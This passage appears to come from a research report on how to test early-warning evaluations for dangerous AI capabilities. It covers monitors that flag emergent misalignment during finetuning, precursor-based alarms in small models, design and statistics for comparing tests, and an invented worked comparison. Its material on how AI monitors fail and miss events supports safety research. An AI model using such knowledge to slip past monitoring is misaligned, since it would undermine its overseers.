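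Scoring checkpoints one by one can penalise early warning. Suppose another monitor always raised its alarm two checkpoints before the event. In these 24 runs, it would flag up to 48 checkpoints that were still safe, a false positive rate of about 19%, and would look much worse than the real monitor. The real monitor's five false positives all came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were early alarms. In the 12 runs that stayed safe, it raised no alarms. A developer comparing monitors for early warning should therefore count false alarms by run as well as measure accuracy by checkpoint.

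The date of the event was uncertain too. At each checkpoint, the finetuned model answered 72 questions, and another language model graded the answers. Crossing the 6% threshold takes five misaligned answers if all 72 count. A model with a true rate of 4% would cross the threshold by chance 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would stay below it 31% of the time. A lead or delay of one checkpoint could therefore come from chance in the sample of graded answers. The largest average lead for any model and dataset was ten steps, or one checkpoint, for LLaMA on risky financial advice, and it came from only three runs.

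The monitor also needs past examples of the event. In one analysis, Nghiem and colleagues removed several harmful datasets from the data they used to fit it. This left only three dangerous checkpoints in the fitting data for LLaMA and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the monitor then missed every dangerous checkpoint in all three models. A developer watching for a capability that no model has yet shown would also have no past examples to fit the monitor on.

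Even with good examples, the monitor did not always work on a new model. When fitted on the four smaller models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 14B, a larger relative of one of them. Refitting it on Qwen 14B's own training runs reduced the misses to 16%. On Phi-4, another model of about the same size, it worked well without refitting, so a developer could not have known in advance whether refitting would be needed. The event in this experiment was also a change in behaviour rather than a gain in capability. A capability might have precursors that appear earlier, or none that this kind of monitor can detect.

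### Equal rankings, unequal warning

Howe studied whether a precursor of one capability, the copying of repeated sequences, could predict when that capability would appear in each individual run. Howe could not test this with public checkpoints because the ability appeared at the same checkpoint in all five Pythia series examined, which left no difference in timing to predict. The series share the settings that seem to determine the timing, and there is only one run for each configuration. Howe therefore trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and the ability appeared in them between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

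Howe compared two alarms. One went off when the precursor, attention to the previous token, reached a set strength. The other went off when the training loss fell to a set level. Howe chose that level by trying every level on the results, to give this alarm its best chance. Howe scored both alarms by rank correlation, which is 1 if the runs have their alarms in the same order as their events. Both scored 0.977.

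The precursor's median lead time was 975 steps, while the loss rule's was only 50, and in at least one run the loss rule was 25 steps late. Rank correlation can't reveal this difference because it depends only on the order of the runs. An alarm that always went off at the exact moment of the event would get a perfect score despite giving no advance warning. Howe had committed in advance to comparing the two rules by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

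Howe then used the precursor to make forecasts. From the usual delay in the first 15 runs, Howe derived a range of 300 steps in which the ability should appear after the alarm. The ability appeared within that range in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on new models trained under conditions it had not covered. The forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. These new results are stronger evidence than a good fit to old runs, because Howe could not adjust the rule to match them.

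To measure false alarms, Howe also needed runs in which the ability could not form. In ten of these, the training text contained no repetition, so there was nothing to copy. Five others used models with a single layer, which can't develop the ability. The precursor raised no false alarms in the 15 runs. In the ten runs without repetition, however, attending to the previous token didn't help the model, so the precursor never formed.

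Howe's harder test used an artificial language designed to cause false alarms, in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The precursor alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability was blocked from forming. Howe then required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour at the same time as the precursor. This removed all ten false alarms, and in the ten runs where the ability formed, the combined alarm came a median of 1,900 steps beforehand. Zero false alarms in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%.

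An archive of released models would probably not have exposed the precursor's weakness, because such an archive contains few model lines that were certain never to gain the capability. Someone has to create such cases deliberately and make them difficult. If Howe had stopped after the first 15 blocked runs, the precursor alone would have seemed completely reliable.

Hindsight also affected how Howe defined the event. Howe first defined it as the point at which a run reached half of its own highest score. In one of the Pythia series, an unusually high score late in training shifted that point, and Howe switched to a fixed score for all runs. Another drawback for early warning was that nobody could have applied the original definition until training was over.

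Caution about these results is warranted because they come from a single-author preprint on one simple capability, and most of the evidence is from tiny models trained on artificial languages. Howe recorded predictions in a public code repository before running the experiments, but no independent registry holds them. The paper lists many predictions and rules that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely but doesn't replace a replication by someone else.

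Howe points out that the method would be hard to use on frontier models even with a known precursor. Companies do each of their largest training runs only once, so they don't have 30 copies to learn the usual delay from, or a blocked copy to check for false alarms.

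## How should a new evaluation be tested against the current standard?

Howe could compare two alarms fairly because both were tested on the same training runs and were meant to predict the same event. Researchers comparing evaluations of large models have far fewer runs, but they can use the same design by running both tests on the same models under rules fixed in advance.

Medicine has a checklist, *QUADAS-C* (Yang, Mallett and colleagues, 2021), for judging bias in studies that compare tests. It extends an older checklist for single tests, because a study can measure each test well and still compare them in a biased way. The paper cites an overview of 238 reviews comparing medical tests, only two of which had checked for bias in the comparison itself or planned to. The University of Bristol now recommends using QUADAS-C, with some adaptation, alongside QUADAS-3, a newer version of the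 single-test checklist.

### Setting up the comparison

The researchers first write down the target event, the evidence that will show it has happened, and who will decide when it happened. For a cyber evaluation, the event could be that a panel of security specialists gets an unprotected version of the model to complete an unfamiliar attack in at least three of ten attempts. The panel should not have designed the new evaluation or the current standard, or seen the results of either.

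They then freeze both tests, including the tasks, tools, alert thresholds, warning window and rules for awkward cases. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) lists several such rules, including how to group alerts on neighbouring days and how to treat multiple alerts for one event. An AI evaluation needs similar rules for a model line that crosses the alert threshold, falls below it in the next version and then crosses it again.

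One of Howe's failures shows why it matters to freeze the warning rule before testing it on new runs. In experiments on small networks, a signal based on the network's internal activity gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation. Howe then froze the rule and tried it on new runs, where it raised false alarms. The signal had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method, not the approaching event.

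Both tests must also run on the same model versions, on the same dates and with the same elicitation budget. Copies of one model can take both tests, whereas some medical studies have to randomly assign each patient to one. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no later adjustment can make results comparable if they come from different models, procedures and scales. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that hospitals use to identify patients who are getting worse. It avoided this problem by running all six on the same 362,926 patient encounters and matching the thresholds. A machine-learning score did best, followed by the National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI.

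Yang and colleagues also ask whether taking one test could affect a model's result on the other. A model won't remember an earlier test, but a developer might train the next version on the test logs. The researchers can reduce this risk by running both tests on each version at about the same time and keeping the logs out of training data.

The comparison also needs negative cases, which are lines in which the event does not occur. Howe requires at least five in the data used to set thresholds and another five in the data used to test them. Five is a bare minimum, because even zero false alarms in five negative cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%.

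People who grade open-ended answers or judge borderline cases, such as Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcut solutions, should not know which model produced them or whether the event later occurred. An AI grader that isn't told the outcome can't be swayed by it, but it can still shift the alarm date by scoring answers higher or lower than experts would. Jin and colleagues found that their AI grader ranked answers in roughly the same order as human experts but scored their harmfulness 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. If experts had set an alert threshold of 50 based on their own scoring, the AI grader could trigger it with answers that experts would score at about 32.

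Finally, the researchers report the gain for each line, its uncertainty, and each test's misses and false alarms. Leaving any of these out can hide how a test achieved its lead time. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested whether AI models could warn of hazards in 481 videos. The most sensitive models missed fewer hazards, but mainly because they gave more warnings before there was any sign of the hazard. Two of them had median lead times above 3 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for most models. The paper suggests they warned so often that some valid warnings happened to come early.

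### What outsiders can do without the developer

An outside evaluator can carry out much of this design alone, but only on models that the public can use.

| Step | Outside evaluator alone | Needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Define and date the event | Write the definition and test released models | Unprotected or unreleased versions |
| Freeze both tests | Yes, if the standard test is public | Any tasks or thresholds the company keeps private |
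| Run both tests on the same models | Yes, for versions still on sale or with public weights | Withdrawn versions and checkpoints |
| Include negative cases | Train small models that cannot gain the capability | Train large models that cannot gain it |
| Score without knowing the outcome, and report | Yes | No |

Outsiders can run safety benchmarks through AI companies' public interfaces. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this with up to 22 models from nine developers. But they could not fully control which version of a model answered, so nobody can be sure of repeating the tests on exactly the same models.

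Public interfaces also put filters between the evaluator and the model. In Jin and colleagues' tests, such filters silently dropped up to 78.6% of replies. A dangerous capability test run through a public interface may measure the filter instead of the model, and its warning could come months after the model gained the capability. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators assessing misuse may need models without safety training, along with permission to finetune them. Only the developer can provide these unless the weights are public.

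### How many model lines are enough?

The simplest analysis is the sign test. Researchers count the lines in which each evaluation raised its alarm first, leaving out ties. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each evaluation were equally likely to be first in any line.

With eight lines there are 2⁸, or 256, possible sequences of wins. The new test wins at least six times in 37 of them. Including equally uneven results in favor of the current standard doubles this to 74 out of 256, or 0.29.

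| Lines in which the new test is earlier | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.03 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.29 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.07 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.04 |

Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05, which is impossible with five lines even if the new test beats the current standard on all of them. Accounting for the size of each gain doesn't remove this limit unless the researchers also assume something about how the gains are distributed.

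A small comparison can easily miss a real advantage. Suppose the new test gives earlier warning in three-quarters of all model lines. In a comparison of eight lines, it would have to be earlier in all eight to reach conventional statistical significance, which has a 10% chance of happening. An 80% chance of reaching significance would require about 30 lines.

As with choosing tasks from an archive, trying several new tests makes a lucky success more likely. With five worthless tests, there is about an 8% chance that at least one gives earlier warning in all six lines. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) makes a similar point about ranking several models on one test, and recommends accounting for both the number of comparisons and the fact that all the models answered the same questions.

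These calculations treat each line as an independent case, but lines are rarely independent. Two lines from one developer may share data, training methods and staff, so a test that works on one will probably work on the other. If six lines come from three developers and each developer's two lines always agree, a result of 6 out of 6 should be counted as 3 out of 3, which raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.25.

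For an average gain, a standard formula shows how much information partial overlap removes. If *n* lines come in groups of *m*, and gains within a group have correlation *ρ*, then

effective number of lines = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

If eight lines form four pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 between the lines in each pair, they provide about as much evidence as 5.3 independent lines. If all eight have that correlation with one another because the whole industry uses similar methods, they provide only as much as 1.8 independent lines.

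Models from different companies can be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Testing for more capabilities doesn't remove the dependence between results either. Testing four model lines for three capabilities each gives twelve event dates, but all the models come from the same four developers.

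Researchers can estimate uncertainty more realistically by resampling by developer instead of by model. Wang and colleagues did this for the correlation between AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, but the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

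### Is the new test only tracking general ability?

A new test may raise its alarm early simply because its score rises with general ability. If the score rose in exact step with a general capability index, some threshold on the index would flag the same models on the same dates, so the new test would give no earlier warning and no fewer false alarms. The index would also cost almost nothing to use, since other organisations already publish the scores. A new test therefore has to beat such an index as well as the current standard. It should also beat a plain time trend, which raises the alarm on a date estimated from how long earlier model lines took to reach the event.

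This concern applies to hazardous-knowledge tests in particular. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 general benchmarks into one capability score and checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it across chat models of the time. The correlation was between 81% and 88% for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Ordinary question-answering benchmarks had similar correlations, such as 78% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues did not consider this a flaw in WMDP, because it is meant to show whether developers have suppressed dangerous knowledge. But a general capability index would have ranked those models in much the same order, so a high WMDP score may have given little warning beyond what the index already provided.

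Later work has found similar patterns in newer benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract from large sets of benchmark scores are often just proxies for model size. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead of size.

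Zhu took four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work and tried to predict scores on each from other information about the same 96 model configurations. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation in scores. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and a more detailed summary with three factors explained 81%. A new benchmark therefore has little to add beyond the average, though Zhu's results suggest that the average misses some useful information.

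Zhu turns this into two checks for benchmark builders. The first is to remove the effect of release date from all the scores and see whether the new benchmark is still distinct from general ability. The second is to test whether several underlying factors predict the new benchmark better than one average does. In Zhu's view, a benchmark that fails both only remeasures the general trend of progress. Both checks use public scores, so they are an easy way to screen a new test. However, they don't measure warning time, and a benchmark that passes them could still give a late warning.

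Safety benchmarks measure more than one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight of them across 134 models and found three separate abilities, which explained 77% of the variation, compared with 47% for a single ability. But most of the eight benchmarks concern how models respond to harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about tests of dangerous skills.

Small samples can mislead here too. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A finding from seven models that a new test is unrelated to general ability may not hold when more models are tested.

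A specific test can be worth having even if it only ties with the general index on ordinary model lines. Howe studied small networks that memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly learn to handle new ones. In ordinary runs, the overall size of a network's weights gave useful warning of this change. But when Howe held the weights during training at a size where ordinary networks never made the change, the median warning from weight size fell to zero steps. A probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, although it was more prone to false alarms in other data.

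A general capability index could fail in the same way if a developer trained a modest model intensively on hacking. The comparison should therefore include model lines in which general ability does not predict the dangerous skill, such as strong models whose developers removed the relevant material from the training data, or weaker models with specialised training.

### From raw dates to a verdict

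In an invented comparison for a cyber capability, researchers follow 16 model lines for a year, and the event occurs in eight of them. They run every test on the first day of each month. Before seeing any results, they use older lines to set each test's threshold, aiming for false alarms in about one negative line in eight. They choose a 12-month warning window and count a miss as a lead time of zero. They also agree that a gain of less than a month would not matter, and write down what each verdict would require.

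| Verdict | Required result |
|---|---|
| Earlier | A p-value below 0.05 in favour of the new test, with a false-alarm rate no higher than the standard's |
| Not earlier | A 95% interval for the average gain that lies entirely below one month |
| Earlier only at the cost of more false alarms | A p-value below 0.05 and a higher false-alarm rate, with no advantage left once the rates match |
| Undecidable | Anything else |

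Lines A and B come from one developer, C and D from another, and the rest from four more developers. The index is an average of public general benchmarks.

| Line | Standard test's alarm | New test's alarm | General index's alarm | Event | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 June | 1 March | 1 April | 1 November | 3 months |
| B | 1 July | 1 May | 1 May | 1 October | 2 months |
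| C | 1 May | 1 April | 1 April | 1 October | 1 month |
| D | 1 August | 1 June | 1 July | 1 December | 2 months |
| E | 1 June | 1 July | 1 June | 1 December | −1 month |
| F | 1 September | 1 May | 1 June | 1 December | 4 months |
| G | 1 April | None | 1 May | 1 August | −4 months |
| H | 1 July | 1 June | 1 June | 1 September | 1 month |

The new test was earlier in six of eight lines (p = 0.29). The average gain was one month, with a 95% interval of −1.1 to +3.1 months if the gains are roughly normally distributed. Leaving out line G, where the new test missed the event, would raise the average to 1.7 months and shift the interval to 0.2–3.2 months. Because that would look like a clear success, the researchers had to decide how to count misses before they saw the data.

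The result weakens further if each developer is counted only once, which gives the new test four wins out of six and a p-value of 0.69. In lines C, E and H, the alarms were only one testing interval apart. Because the tests were monthly, the two scores could have crossed their thresholds anywhere from a day or so to almost two months apart. Without those three lines, the new test wins four out of five, with a p-value of 0.38.

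The false alarms don't show which test is better either. In the eight lines without the event, the standard test raised one false alarm and the new test raised two. The true rates could be anywhere from below 1% to 53% for the standard test and from 3% to 65% for the new one.

The general index also raised two false alarms. The new test beat it in lines A, D and F, lost in E and G, and tied in the other three. There is no sign that the new test detects anything about cyber capability that the index misses.

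The plain time trend set the alarm for 1 June in every line. This was before all eight events, but it was also a false alarm in all eight negative lines. The new test avoided six of those false alarms and added none, so all six differences favored it (p = 0.03). Unlike the time trend, it can therefore tell some safe lines from dangerous ones.

The comparison doesn't settle whether the new test gives earlier warning than the standard. The p-value is too high to conclude that it does, with or without extra false alarms. The interval for the gain in warning time extends well above one month, so the researchers can't conclude "not earlier" either. If they had treated the high p-value as proof of no gain, they could have discarded a test that gives three months' more warning.

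### Would the gain change a decision?

An earlier alarm is useful to a developer only if it changes what happens. Suppose safeguards take four months to put in place. In the invented comparison, the standard test left enough time in five lines and the new test in six. Only the new test left enough time in B and F, but it missed the event in G, where the standard test was in time. In line A, the new test's alarm came three months earlier, but this changed nothing because the standard alarm already left five months.

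A developer might also get the same gain more cheaply by running the standard test more often. Testing monthly instead of quarterly cuts the average wait for the next test from 1.5 months to 0.5, so an alarm comes one month earlier on average.

A developer can also use both tests and act on whichever alarm comes first, which gives it enough time in seven of the eight lines. If the tests' false alarms were in different lines, the total would rise from one to three, so the developer would have two more false alarms and be ready for two more events. If dangerous lines were rarer, with ten negative lines for each positive one, there would be ten extra false alarms for each extra event. Adding the general index to the standard test instead would also give enough time in seven lines.

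Ten false alarms may be acceptable if a miss could lead to many deaths. An inconclusive result is also some evidence. Six wins out of eight are about 2.8 times as likely if the new test gives earlier warning in three-quarters of lines as if it does so in only half. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a real advantage at 74%. That is too weak for a journal, but it might reasonably persuade a company to run an inexpensive extra test.

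Barnett and Thiergart give a further reason not to wait for firm proof. Forecasts based on evaluations have no track record, and there may be few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. They would require developers to halt work on high-risk systems unless they can show that the assumptions behind their safety evaluations are very likely to be true. Under that rule, an uncertain warning would still be a reason for caution.

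However, frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond to real ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Resuscitation*, a review of research on hospital emergencies, warns that overly sensitive alarms can desensitise staff, who may then fail to act when a patient is in danger. The same effect could cancel the benefit of the second test. Suppose a company that uses only the standard test acts on 95% of alarms. It would be ready for an average of 4.75 of the eight events. With both tests, it could be ready for seven if it acted on every alarm, but if false alarms cut its response rate to 60%, it would be ready for an average of only 4.2. The second test helps only if the company still acts on more than about 68% of alarms.

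Nobody seems to have measured how AI companies' response rates change with false alarms. Hospitals sometimes set alarm thresholds to keep the workload manageable, and *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026) examines doing this by the number of alarms per 100 patient-days. An AI developer could likewise decide how many full responses it can carry out in a year and set its alert thresholds to match. It could also give the less proven test a smaller response, such as immediate retesting with new tasks. That would use up some of the time gained, but the company would not have to pause a release every time the new test raised an alarm.
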